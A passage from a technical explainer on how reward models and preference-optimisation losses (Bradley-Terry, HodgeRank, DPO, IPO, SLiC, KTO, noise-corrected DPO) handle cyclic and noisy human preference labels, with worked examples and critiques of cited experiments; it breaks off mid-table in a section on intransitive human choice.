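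Their second experiment used a public data set in which labellers judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The researchers counted how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to get round safety training. A model trained on the harmlessness labels did this on 3.7% of prompts, a model trained on the helpfulness labels did it on 52.4%, and a model trained on both did it on 25.1%. The Borda theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because the pairs were not a uniform sample and a neural network computed the rewards, but the experiment shows a single reward averaging over two conflicting standards.

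Borda voting also gives labellers a reason to lie if they care about the outcome and can coordinate. In the 51–49 example, the majority could pretend to prefer C to B. That would lower B's score to 0.49 and raise C's to 0.50, leaving A first with 0.51.

Xiao and colleagues argue that such failures may be rarer in practice. If people label every pair exactly once, each observed share is 0 or 1, and the Borda order ranks responses by number of wins. So a response that wins all its comparisons comes first. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well despite failing standard tests for voting rules.

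The explanation seems weak, because the theorem concerns the winner among the recorded labels, which may not be the population's favourite. If a different random person labels each pair in the 51–49 example, A wins both its comparisons only about 26% of the time. The explanation also requires people to label every pair, but a typical response appears in one comparison.

Xiao and colleagues propose training only on the majority's choice when a pair has several labels. This puts A first in the 51–49 example. In the example of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, however, it treats every step of the cycle as a certain win, so all three rewards are equal.

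### Splitting the log odds into rewards and a cyclic component

Another way to find rewards is to fit the log odds directly. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, do this with a method known as HodgeRank. They treat the comparisons as flows along the lines of the comparison graph, and choose the scores whose differences come closest to those flows. With log odds ℓ<sub>ij</sub> as the flows, the method minimises

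$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{ij}\,\big[\ell_{ij}-(r_i-r_j)\big]^2$$

The cyclic component is what remains after subtracting the reward differences. No assignment of rewards can reproduce any of it. In the running example with equal sampling, it is a third of the cycle sum on each step.

| Step | Log odds | Reward part | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| B over C | 2.20 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
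| C over A | 0.41 | −1.19 | 1.60 |
| Once around the circle | 4.80 | 0 | 4.80 |

The two parts are perpendicular, so their squares add up to the square of the whole. The squared log odds total 9.82, and the cyclic component accounts for 7.68 of that, or 78%. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic component to measure how far to trust the ranking. They stress that a large cyclic component need not come from errors.

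Cycles of three can also be separated from longer ones. If people compare six responses only in a ring, no three responses have all been compared with one another, but the log odds around the ring may still not sum to zero. Cycles of three often involve closely ranked items. For example, a group of diners might have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet almost all prefer the second group of foods to the first. The ranking of the two groups would then be reliable, even though the rankings within each group would not be.

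HodgeRank gives rewards of 0.60, 0 and −0.60 in the example, while Bradley-Terry training gives 0.42, 0 and −0.42. They differ because Bradley-Terry training matches probabilities, and the logistic curve flattens out for strong preferences. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) points out that comparing every pair equally often therefore doesn't guarantee that win-loss data will give the reward part of the log odds.

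The two methods agree when all the preferences are close to even. Near zero, the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(*t*) ≈ 1/2 + *t*/4. Substituting this into the fitting equations gives

$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,\big[\ell_{ij}-(r_i-r_j)\big]\approx 0$$

These are the equations for the least-squares rewards. Xing proves that for small log odds the Bradley-Terry fit equals this weighted projection up to an error that shrinks as the cube of the log odds.

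The projection also explains why the rewards depend on how often people compare each pair. On a single cycle, the number of comparisons times the cyclic component must be the same on every step, so the error is smallest for the pairs that people compare most often. If they compare A with C ten times as often as the other pairs, the cyclic component is 2.29 on each of the two rarely compared steps and 0.23 on the step from C to A. The resulting rewards are −0.09, 0 and 0.09, close to the Bradley-Terry values.

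Xing also calculates that, for small log odds, the best Bradley-Terry model's average loss exceeds that of a model with the true probabilities by about one eighth of the squared cyclic component, averaged over comparisons. The factor is one eighth because getting the log odds wrong by *d* adds about *p*(1−*p*)*d*²/2 to the loss, where *p* is the true probability, and *p*(1−*p*) is close to 1/4 when the log odds are small.

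| Preferences around the circle | One-eighth rule | Actual extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The rule works well for mild cycles, and Xing found it accurate to about a tenth on real votes between chatbots, but it clearly overstates how much strong cycles add to the loss. Because the rule squares the cyclic component, a weak cycle adds very little. A three-way cycle in which each step is won with probability 0.55 adds only 0.005 to a loss of about 0.69, which would be easy to miss in a training log.

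### Every majority can be right and the learned order wrong

A small loss doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, and the ranking can be wrong even without a majority cycle, as it was for the chess player. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People easily notice the difference between B and C but have trouble seeing the difference between A and C, so the log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C, for some small positive ε.

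A majority prefers the better response in every pair, but the log odds don't add up, since A's lead over C would have to be 6ε. The projection spreads this discrepancy over the three pairs. With C's reward set to 0 and equal sampling, its equations are

$$2r_A-r_B=2\varepsilon,\qquad 2r_B-r_A=4\varepsilon$$

The solution is 8ε/3 for A and 10ε/3 for B, so the model ranks B first.

Xing notes that the reversal persists at ε = 0.4, where preferences are no longer close to even. About 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. Solving the exact fitting equations gives rewards of roughly 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. B gets the higher reward because its easy wins over C outweigh its narrow losses to A, giving it a Borda score of 0.64 to A's 0.60. B overtakes A in the same way in the 51–49 example, but there the cause is disagreement between people rather than limited attention.

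A developer who saw only the votes could not tell which cause was at work. Xing shows that if labellers may also have a default leaning towards one response in each pair, such as the first one they read, any set of rewards can explain the same votes. If they have no such leanings, the three majorities establish the order A, B, C, but not the size of the gaps. In this example, the votes contain the right order, but Bradley-Terry training fails to recover it.

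### A finite fit requires contradictory labels

In the cases so far, some finite set of rewards has fit the labels best. When the labels are perfectly consistent, however, training pushes the rewards apart without limit. The best-fitting probability for a pair can then be exactly 0 or 1, as Butler and Whelan explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

Each label can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. Finite best-fitting rewards exist if and only if there is a path along the arrows from every response to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) attributes this theorem to Lester Ford's 1957 work, while *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) also credits Zermelo's chess paper.

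If the comparisons link all the responses, Ford's condition holds exactly when every label belongs to a label cycle, counting two opposite labels on one pair as a cycle of two. Label cycles therefore keep the rewards finite, even though no rewards can fit them perfectly. With only the three labels A over B, B over C and A over C, the best-fitting gaps are infinite. Adding one label for C over A brings the gap between A and C down to about 0.84.

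The gap between two items' fitted scores can be finite even when everyone prefers the same item. In the 51–49 example, everyone prefers B to C, but C wins some comparisons with A, and A wins some with B, so a chain of wins leads from C back to B.

With many labels per pair, some will almost certainly contradict each other. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses a simple sufficient condition, that the comparisons link all the responses and that each side of every compared pair wins at least once. The probability of meeting this condition approaches one as the number of labels per pair grows. If each label has a 90% chance of favoring the same response, ten labels are unanimous about 35% of the time and fifty labels only 0.5% of the time.

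Data for reward models are usually at the other extreme. A pair with only one label is always unanimous. Pairs taken from a single ranking also never contradict each other, so in a table with a separate reward for each response, every gap between rewards would be infinite. The theorem of Xiao and colleagues about one label per pair has the same problem. A response that wins all its comparisons has no finite best reward, so the theorem describes a trainable model only if the size of rewards is limited.

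### Penalties, early stopping and shared weights in neural reward models

Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid infinite rewards by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards to the loss. The loss then always has a unique, finite minimum, and with equal sampling the rewards still follow the Borda order. But for unanimous pairs, λ determines the size of the reward gap. If the only label is that A beat B, λ = 0.1 gives a gap of about 2.1 and a predicted 89% chance that A is preferred. Reducing λ to 0.01 raises the gap to 3.9 and the prediction to 98%.

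Stopping training early has a similar effect. The gap between the rewards widens quickly at first, when the predicted probability of the label is near one half, but each step adds less as that probability approaches 1. With a single label, both rewards starting at zero and a step size of 0.1, the gap is about 2.9 after 100 steps and 7.6 after 10,000. It grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps and has no upper limit.

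Neither remedy fixes the errors that cycles cause. If all rewards start at zero, the first training step changes each response's reward in proportion to its wins minus half its comparisons. If all pairs are compared equally often, this step puts the responses in Borda order, and further small steps preserve that order. In the example where people compare A with C ten times as often as the other pairs, the first step puts C above A. For a symmetric cycle, the rewards stay at zero.

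Sharing weights between responses makes a bigger difference. Consider just the network's last layer, which multiplies each internal feature of a response by a weight and adds up the results. When training has found the best weights for this layer, there is one fitting equation per feature in place of one per response:

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{ij}\,\big[p_{ij}-\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big]\,(x_i-x_j)=0$$

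Here *x* is the value of the feature, such as response length. With length as a feature, the model must correctly predict how much longer the chosen responses are than the rejected ones on average, but it no longer has to predict how many comparisons each response wins.

The Borda order can then fail as well. Suppose length is the only feature, and in the running example B is 200 words long, A is 100 and C is close to zero. With equal sampling, the best weight is about 0.20 per hundred words, so the rewards are about 0.40 for B, 0.20 for A and 0 for C. B comes first although 90% of people prefer A to B and A has the higher Borda score. Real networks have thousands of features, so their errors should be less crude, but the theorem assumes that the reward of each response can vary freely. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, the model may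 rank one response below another even if everybody prefers the first.

Shared weights can also keep the rewards finite. If labellers prefer the longer response in one pair and the shorter in another, no weight on length fits both labels, so the best weight is finite even though the pairs have no response in common. This works only if the network is too limited to tell the two cases apart. No network can get the average loss on a three-label cycle below 0.693, but most data sets contain few such cycles, and a large enough network can learn to score the chosen response higher in every pair outside them.

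The size of the rewards then depends heavily on the penalty and on when training stops. This matters because doubling every reward gap has the same effect on the language model as halving β.

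## How do other training losses respond to inconsistent labels?

Many developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels. The loss then determines how much each label changes the model, what happens when labels conflict, and whether the penalty for diverging from the reference model has any effect.

Most of these losses depend on one quantity. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, write

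$$h(A,B)=\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

The shift is the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the model writing A instead of B. At a shift of 0 the odds are those of the reference model, and at a shift of 1 they are 2.7 times as high. Raheja and Pochhi present three common losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC, as different functions of the shift. Like reward gaps, shifts add up to zero around any cycle of responses, so a model trained with any of these losses cannot reproduce preferences with a non-zero cycle sum, and each loss leads to a different compromise.

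### DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(\text{chosen},\text{rejected})\big)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the Bradley-Terry loss with the reward written as β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>), where π is the model being trained and π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model. If a share *p* of the labels favours A over B, the loss is lowest when the log-odds of writing A rather than B have shifted from the reference model's by log(*p*/(1−*p*)) divided by β. With a 60–40 split and β = 0.1, this shift multiplies the odds by 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58.

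In the running example, 90% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, and the Bradley-Terry rewards under equal sampling are 0.42, 0 and −0.42. If the reference model writes the three responses equally often, DPO at β = 0.1 trains it to write A 98.5% of the time, B 1.5% and C 0.02%, although most people prefer C to A. Training a reward model first would not help, because DPO and RLHF have the same best solution whether or not the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model, provided the fitted rewards are finite (proved by Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*). In an even cycle, where each response beats the next with probability 2/3, the rewards are equal and DPO returns the reference model.

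A larger language model has the same problem. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits DPO's extra loss into a part from limited model capacity and a part from the preferences. It measures the second part by the average squared cycle sum over random triples of responses. More capacity can make the first part arbitrarily small, but under some boundedness assumptions the total can't fall below a fixed multiple of this average.

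Wills and colleagues also measure how often training raises the odds of the response a person prefers. In the running example, DPO does this for 73% of choices, while a predictor free to treat each pair separately would do it for 80%. Their theorem bounds the gap by the square root of twice the extra loss. That bound is 65 percentage points here, while the actual gap is 7, so we can't infer much from the extra loss alone about how many choices a model gets wrong.

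### Unanimous labels cancel DPO's penalty

If every label favours A over B, the best reward gap is infinite and the best DPO model gives B zero probability. This holds for any value of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, because an infinite gap divided by β is still infinite. Azar and colleagues conclude that the penalty weakens as preferences approach certainty.

They trace the problem to what DPO maximises. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF both maximise a response's average log odds of winning, minus the penalty. Log odds have no upper limit, and raising a probability of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to them, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90% does.

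People don't have to be unanimous for this to happen. If 80% of people prefer A, all three labels on a pair will favour A about half the time. Most pairs in preference data have only one label. When DPO with β = 0.1 predicts such a label with 95% confidence, it has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by 19<sup>10</sup>, about 6 trillion.

Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF works better in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits, its reward gaps stay finite and the KL penalty works as intended. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. They acknowledge that early stopping still limits overfitting in DPO. Shared weights also limit it when similar pairs have conflicting labels. The argument therefore describes the limit that DPO training approaches, and a short run may stop well before reaching it.

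To illustrate it, they trained a model with three possible responses on the labels A over B, B over C and A over C. DPO converged to writing only A at every penalty strength they tried. In another test they used two contradictory labels, A over B and B over A, and a response C that was in neither comparison. They report that DPO ignored the reference model here too. The two labels they list can't have this effect, because the DPO loss on them depends only on the odds of A against B, not on the probability of C. The probability of a response does go to zero if it loses every comparison it appears in, which follows from Ford's condition for a finite fit.

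### IPO

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), the alternative that Azar and colleagues propose, maximises the probability of winning itself, which cannot exceed 1. Its loss is

$$\Big(h(\text{chosen},\text{rejected})-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Each label sets a finite target for the shift in log-odds. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the odds by 148. A stronger penalty (a larger β) lowers the target, even if all the labels agree. Raheja and Pochhi write the loss with a target twice as high, which is equivalent to halving β.

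When labels on one pair conflict, the best shift is the average of their targets, (2*p*−1)/(2β). For a 60–40 split at β = 0.1, the shift is 1, which multiplies the odds by 2.7, compared with 58 for DPO.

If each label counts as +1 or −1, the averages in the running example of a cycle are 0.8 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and −0.2 for A over C. When the pairs are sampled equally often, fitting score differences to these averages by least squares gives scores of 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C. IPO divides these scores by 2β, so at β = 0.1 the model produces A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%.

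IPO ranks the responses in the same order as DPO, for the same reason. Azar and colleagues show that IPO's best solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by an exponential of its average probability of beating a response from the model that wrote the training data. That average is a weighted Borda score. IPO gives A a lower probability than DPO does, but only because of scale. Reducing IPO's β to 0.024 would give exactly the probabilities that DPO gives at 0.1. IPO's ranking also depends on how often people compare each pair. If they compare A with C more than four times as often as each of the other pairs, the order reverses, and the threshold is the same for a Bradley-Terry model.

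IPO cannot meet all its targets exactly even when the labels form a perfect ranking. With one label each for A over B, B over C and A over C, the target shift is the same for all three pairs, but the shift from C to A must equal the sum of the other two. The least-squares solution makes A's share 96% at β = 0.1 and 45% at β = 1, while DPO would push it toward 100% at both values. If the third label is C over A instead, the targets cancel and IPO returns the reference model.

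*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls IPO "preference model free". IPO doesn't assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but it still learns one number per response, so it cannot represent a cycle. An online version of IPO, which compares fresh responses from the model being trained, is equivalent to Nash-MD, a method based on game theory.

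Azar and colleagues tested IPO and DPO on four responses. The first beats the second 99% of the time, the second beats the third 75% of the time, and the third beats the first 75% of the time. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. They report that, at a penalty of 0.1, the model trained with IPO chose the fourth response and the model trained with DPO chose the first. They attribute the DPO result to the first response's 99% win rate over the second.

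That explanation is incomplete. If people compare all pairs equally often, the fourth response has the highest Borda score, and its Bradley-Terry reward is about 0.85 higher than the first's. DPO would then choose the fourth response almost every time. Uneven sampling could produce the reported result. For example, if people compared only the first response with the second and the second with the fourth, the first would get the highest reward. So the test doesn't show that IPO handles cycles better than DPO.

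IPO also constrains the model only partially. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss keeps the ratio between two responses' probabilities near the reference model's ratio, but does not keep each probability near its reference value. Both probabilities could fall together while the model moves towards text that nobody compared.

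### SLiC and the hinge loss

Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the chosen response leads by a set margin. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write it in terms of the shift:

$$\max\big(0,\;1-\beta\,h(\text{chosen},\text{rejected})\big)$$

The original method compares the probabilities of the two responses without dividing them by the reference model's probabilities. It also adds a standard language-modelling loss, which keeps the model's text close to what it wrote before this training. The calculations here use only the hinge term.

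Under the hinge loss, training on unanimous labels raises the shift in log-odds to 1/β and no further. Conflicting labels give the same result unless they are evenly split. With a 60–40 split, increasing the shift lowers the loss on 60% of labels and raises it on the other 40% at the same rate, so the total loss keeps falling until the shift reaches 1/β. At β = 0.1, this shift multiplies the odds by about 22,000 whether the majority is 51% or 100%, so the result reflects which response the majority preferred but not how large the majority was.

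With the hinge loss, the best solution in the running example puts A a full margin above B and B a full margin above C, so the model writes A more than 99.9% of the time. In an even cycle, every way of scoring the three responses gives the same total loss, as long as no two differ by more than one margin. Training that starts at the reference model therefore isn't pushed away from it, but if random variation between batches puts one response ahead, the hinge loss doesn't pull it back, whereas DPO and IPO would.

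### KTO scores one response at a time

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replace comparisons with a label of good or bad on each response. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let *r* be the log ratio log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) for one response and *z*<sub>0</sub> the reference point, an estimate of how far the whole model has moved from the reference model. With equal weight on good and bad labels, the losses are

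$$\text{good: } 1-\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big)\qquad\qquad \text{bad: } 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big)$$

To train on comparisons, Ethayarajh and colleagues count the chosen response as good and the rejected one as bad. If a share *p* of labels favours A over B, A is good with probability *p* and bad otherwise, and its average loss simplifies to

$$p-(2p-1)\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_A-z_0)\big)$$

Whenever *p* exceeds one half, raising A's probability lowers this loss. By the same calculation, so does lowering B's. The minority labels cancel only some of the majority labels, so the net push is towards A. Ethayarajh and colleagues hold the reference point fixed in their proofs. Under that assumption the push never reverses, so the model with the lowest loss writes only A. A 60–40 split therefore leads to the same model as a unanimous vote, but the push is a fifth as strong.

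Theorem 4.3 in their paper compares this with DPO. It concerns one prompt with two possible responses, where a majority *p* prefers A and the rest prefer B. If

$$p^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)<(1-p)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)$$

the best DPO model still writes B more often than A, while a KTO update raises the odds of A relative to B.

How strongly the reference model must favour B depends on the split and on β. At β = 0.1, it must favour B by more than about 7 to 1 for a 55–45 split, 58 to 1 for 60–40, and 4,800 to 1 for 70–30. A ratio of 58 to 1 is ordinary for whole responses. For example, if two responses are each 100 tokens long and the tokens in one are on average 5% more probable, that response is about 130 times as probable as the other.

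Even so, the theorem is weak evidence of a fault in DPO. It compares where DPO training ends with the direction of a KTO update. Starting from the reference model, DPO also raises the odds of A, until they are 58 times as high. If B is still more likely after that, it's because the penalty has kept the model close to its starting point, as intended. The result also doesn't depend on labelling errors, since a true 60% preference recorded without error would have the same effect.

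Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the theorem suggests better worst-case outcomes for KTO with intransitive feedback. But the theorem covers two contradictory labels on one pair of responses, and the intransitivity that matters here is a majority cycle, which needs at least three responses. Contradictory labels would be intransitive if someone's preferences were a fixed list of statements, because a transitive list could not contain both "A over B" and "B over A". If preferences are probabilities instead, a Bradley-Terry model fits a 60–40 split exactly with a reward gap of 0.41.

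With three responses, KTO adds up each response's wins and losses. In the running example, this pushes A up and C down, so KTO moves the model toward the same response as DPO does. In an even cycle, the good and bad labels cancel for every response, so the model gets no push. KTO also doesn't always follow the majority. In the earlier 51–49 example, A is the Condorcet winner, but KTO initially pushes B up about 25 times as strongly as A.

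Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that KTO in effect ignores noisy and intransitive data, because a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no influence on training. The weight on each label's gradient is proportional to σ(*u*)(1−σ(*u*)), where *u* = β(*r* − *z*<sub>0</sub>). That product is 0.25 at *u* = 0 but only 0.018 at *u* = 4 or −4. In DPO, the weight grows as the model disagrees more with the label, from 0.5 for an even prediction to 0.98 when the reward gap is 4 in the wrong direction.

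This could well protect KTO from mislabelled examples that the model has already learned to recognise. It could also make KTO discard correct labels that are hard to learn, as its developers acknowledge. But the push depends on how far the response's probability has moved, not on whether the label belongs to a cycle. At the start of training every response has *u* = 0, so all labels count fully, including mistaken and cyclic ones. Close contests, where label cycles are most common, may stay near *u* = 0 throughout training.

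KTO outperformed DPO in their experiments, but they didn't isolate the cause. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a data set of AI-generated preferences. KTO scored 53.5% on a set of school mathematics problems and DPO scored 40.0%. When they changed KTO's loss to use DPO's logarithm, which keeps a strong push on contradictory labels, the score fell to 42.5%. We would expect this drop if weakening the push on such labels helps, but the researchers did not vary the amount of noise or the number of preference cycles. Their advice to use DPO on clean, transitive data and KTO on other data therefore rests on a hypothesis about why KTO did well.

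### Smoothing labels and correcting for flips

If a developer knows that labelling errors reverse a share *e* of the labels, the loss can take this into account. Write *L* for the DPO loss on the recorded label and *L*′ for the loss on the opposite label. Conservative DPO, which uses a technique known as label smoothing, trains on

$$(1-e)\,L+e\,L'$$

Every label then counts partly in both directions, so the reward gap that minimizes the loss is finite even for a pair with unanimous labels. At *e* = 0.1 that gap is log 9, or about 2.2. Smoothing moves DPO's fitted probabilities toward 50%, exactly as a second round of label flips would, so it does not undo the original flips. If 90% of people prefer A and flipping 10% of the labels reduces that to 82% in the data, smoothing with *e* = 0.1 reduces the fitted preference to about 76%.

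Chowdhury and colleagues propose subtracting the opposite loss instead:

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L-e\,L'}{1-2e}$$

They call the method robust DPO, and it works because the errors from flipped labels cancel on average. The recorded label is correct with probability 1−*e* and reversed with probability *e*, in which case *L* and *L*′ swap places in the expression. Averaging over both cases cancels the *L*′ terms and leaves *L* with a coefficient of ((1−*e*)² − *e*²)/(1−2*e*), which equals 1. With enough labels, the noisy data therefore give the same loss as clean data would. In the example, the fitted preference goes from 82% back to 90%.

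The drawback is higher variance. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that at a flip rate of *e*, their method needs about 1/(1−2*e*)² times as many labels as DPO needs without noise, which is 1.6 times at a 10% flip rate and 25 times at 40%.

The corrected loss also causes a problem on pairs with a single label. It adds *e*/(1−2*e*) to the weight with which DPO widens the gap between the two responses. This addition is 0.125 at a 10% flip rate and 2 at 40%, and it stays the same however large the gap becomes. On a unanimous pair the loss falls without limit, so the correction makes DPO's overconfidence worse. The proof avoids this by assuming that the model's parameters stay within fixed bounds. In a real network, labels on similar pairs may limit the gap.

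Christiano and colleagues' older approach accounts for label flips in the model's prediction and trains on −log[(1−*e*)σ(β*h*) + *e*σ(−β*h*)]. With a flexible enough model and plenty of labels, minimizing this loss still gives the correct preferences, because the predicted share of recorded labels is right only if the underlying preference is. This holds even though, as Chowdhury and colleagues object, the loss averaged over the flips differs from the clean loss. Labels that strongly contradict the model also have little effect on training, as in KTO.

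The table shows the results of training with each loss on labels with no actual flips, at β = 0.1. The middle columns show how much training multiplies the odds of the majority's choice when there are only two responses. The last column shows how often the trained model writes A in the running example, with equal sampling and a reference model that writes all three responses equally often.

| Loss | 60–40 split | 90–10 split | Unanimous | Share of A in the cycle |
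|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58 | 3.5 billion | no limit | 98% |
| IPO | 2.7 | 55 | 148 | 67% |
| Hinge loss | 22,000 | 22,000 | 22,000 | over 99.9% |
| KTO, fixed reference point | no limit | no limit | no limit | 100% |
| Conservative DPO, *e* = 0.1 | 25 | 3.9 million | 3.5 billion | 96% |
| Robust DPO, *e* = 0.1 | 165 | no limit | no limit | 99.5% |

The same β restrains the model by a different amount in each loss, so a developer would normally tune it separately for each one. All six losses favour A, the response with the highest Borda score, although 60% of people prefer C to A.

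Flip noise has the same effect on IPO as a stronger penalty. Flips multiply every average target by 1−2*e*, which shrinks all the scores in proportion and doesn't change their order. Applying Chowdhury and colleagues' correction to the IPO loss raises the target from 1/(2β) to 1/(2β(1−2*e*)). A developer could get the same result by multiplying β by 1−2*e*.

### Correcting for flips does not remove a cycle

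The correction reverses the effect of flip noise. Like the noise, it never moves a preference probability across one half, so a majority cycle in the recorded preferences remains after the correction. This holds even if the developer guesses the wrong flip rate, as long as the guessed rate is below one half and the corrected values are valid probabilities.

If each label in the running example has a 10% chance of being flipped, the recorded probabilities are 0.82, 0.82 and 0.58, with a cycle sum of about 3.4. An exact correction restores the original 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 and raises the cycle sum to 4.8. At β = 0.1, the correction also raises DPO's share of A from 96% to 98.5%, even though most people rank A below C.

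The correction helps when flips cause the Bradley-Terry model's misfit. For the earlier preferences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.988, correcting at the right rate brings the cycle sum from 0.94 back to zero. Correcting at the wrong rate can introduce a misfit. Suppose there are no flips and the true preferences are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.845, which fit a Bradley-Terry model. A developer who corrects for 10% flips will get 0.75, 0.75 and 0.93, but given the first two, the third would have to be 0.90 to fit the model.

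### Classification losses need only the right order

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order to choose the best one, so it can learn any increasing function of the true reward and doesn't have to reproduce preference probabilities. They call this property order consistency and show that the Bradley-Terry loss has it, as does an alternative that uses ordinary binary classifiers.

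The simplest such classifier looks at one response and predicts whether people chose or rejected it. If the labels on a single pair split 60–40 in favor of A, its scores are log 1.5 for A and −log 1.5 for B. The gap is twice the Bradley-Terry gap, but the order is the same. Unanimous labels again make the gap infinite. In the running example, with equal sampling, the scores are the log odds of each response's overall win rate, which are 0.62, 0 and −0.62, so the responses are again in Borda order.

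Order consistency assumes that a correct order exists, but a majority cycle has none, and the classifier still produces a ranking. The argument also applies better to picking the best of several responses than to RLHF, where the size of reward gaps matters. If a developer used the classifier's scores as rewards for the 60–40 pair without adjusting β, the trained model's odds would rise by a factor of about 3,300 instead of 58.

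Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 training runs, using six base models, two data sets and six levels of label noise. They conclude that the Bradley-Terry model is not necessary and that classifiers are a workable and more flexible alternative.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues compared most of these losses under heavy noise. They used a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to continue film reviews and a sentiment classifier to score how positive each continuation was. The classifier's scores also determined which response in each training pair was better. The researchers kept pairs with a clear difference, reversed 40% of the labels at random, and trained on 10,000 pairs.

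| Training method | Mean score after 400 steps | Mean score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Conservative DPO finished below plain DPO, which makes sense if smoothing acts like more noise. IPO's low score is harder to interpret, because flipping 40% of the labels has the same effect on its best solution as multiplying β by five. A smaller β might have recovered much of the lost score. Robust DPO did best, but the labels were flipped at random and at a single rate, which suits it. The score measures only sentiment, so it wouldn't show whether an aggressive loss had damaged the writing in other ways.

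The correction also helped when they trained a separate reward model on the flipped labels and then used reinforcement learning. The final score was 0.94 with the correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 with neither.

They then used Anthropic's public data set of helpful and harmless dialogue, whose true error rate is unknown, and assumed a rate of 10%. With Llama 2 7B, robust DPO improved the win rate against the data set's chosen responses by 51% relative to the model before preference training, compared with 46% for plain DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. The differences are smaller than in the film-review test, but the three methods rank in the same order.

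Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that the flip rate varies with the response, because people and AI judges make more mistakes on complex or ambiguous text. They trained reward models on ratings of individual responses, reversed some of the training labels and tested on unaltered ones. On a safety data set, a model with no correction explained 64% of the variation in the test labels, and a standard correction based on estimated flip rates raised this to 67%. Methods that allow the error rate to vary between examples explained up to 75%. Their own method, which leaves out labels that conflict with those on similar responses, reached 77%.

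The benefit was less consistent when they used the reward models to train language models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the new method raised the score on one safety test from 0.727 to 0.745 and on another from 0.217 to 0.268. With a Llama model that was already safer, the corresponding gains were 0.012 and 0.036.

Pan and colleagues also used an automatic tool to flag suspicious labels in public data sets. It flagged 4% in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's dialogue data and 48% in a collection of Reddit preferences. The tool looks for labels that are unlikely under a model, so it also flags close calls and real differences of opinion, and it would be a mistake to treat the 48% as a flip rate. At a flip rate that high, Chowdhury and colleagues' correction would need around 500 times as many labels as it would with clean data.

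In both sets of flipping experiments, the true preferences followed a consistent ranking before any labels were flipped, so neither set tests how the losses respond to intransitive preferences. One classifier's scores determined every true preference in the film reviews, and each response in Pan and colleagues' data had its own rating.

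## Do people have intransitive preferences?

In the experiments with flipped labels, the true preferences always followed a ranking, but real people's preferences may not. Researchers have run experiments since the 1950s to find out whether people ever prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They still disagree, mainly because people often answer differently when asked the same question twice.

### How one person can choose in a circle

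*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) shows how a reasonable rule can lead to a cycle, using a case like this one. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are imprecise. If two applicants' scores differ by more than three points, the employer picks the one with the higher score. Otherwise, the employer picks the one with more experience.

| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
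|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6 |
| B | 122 | 4 |
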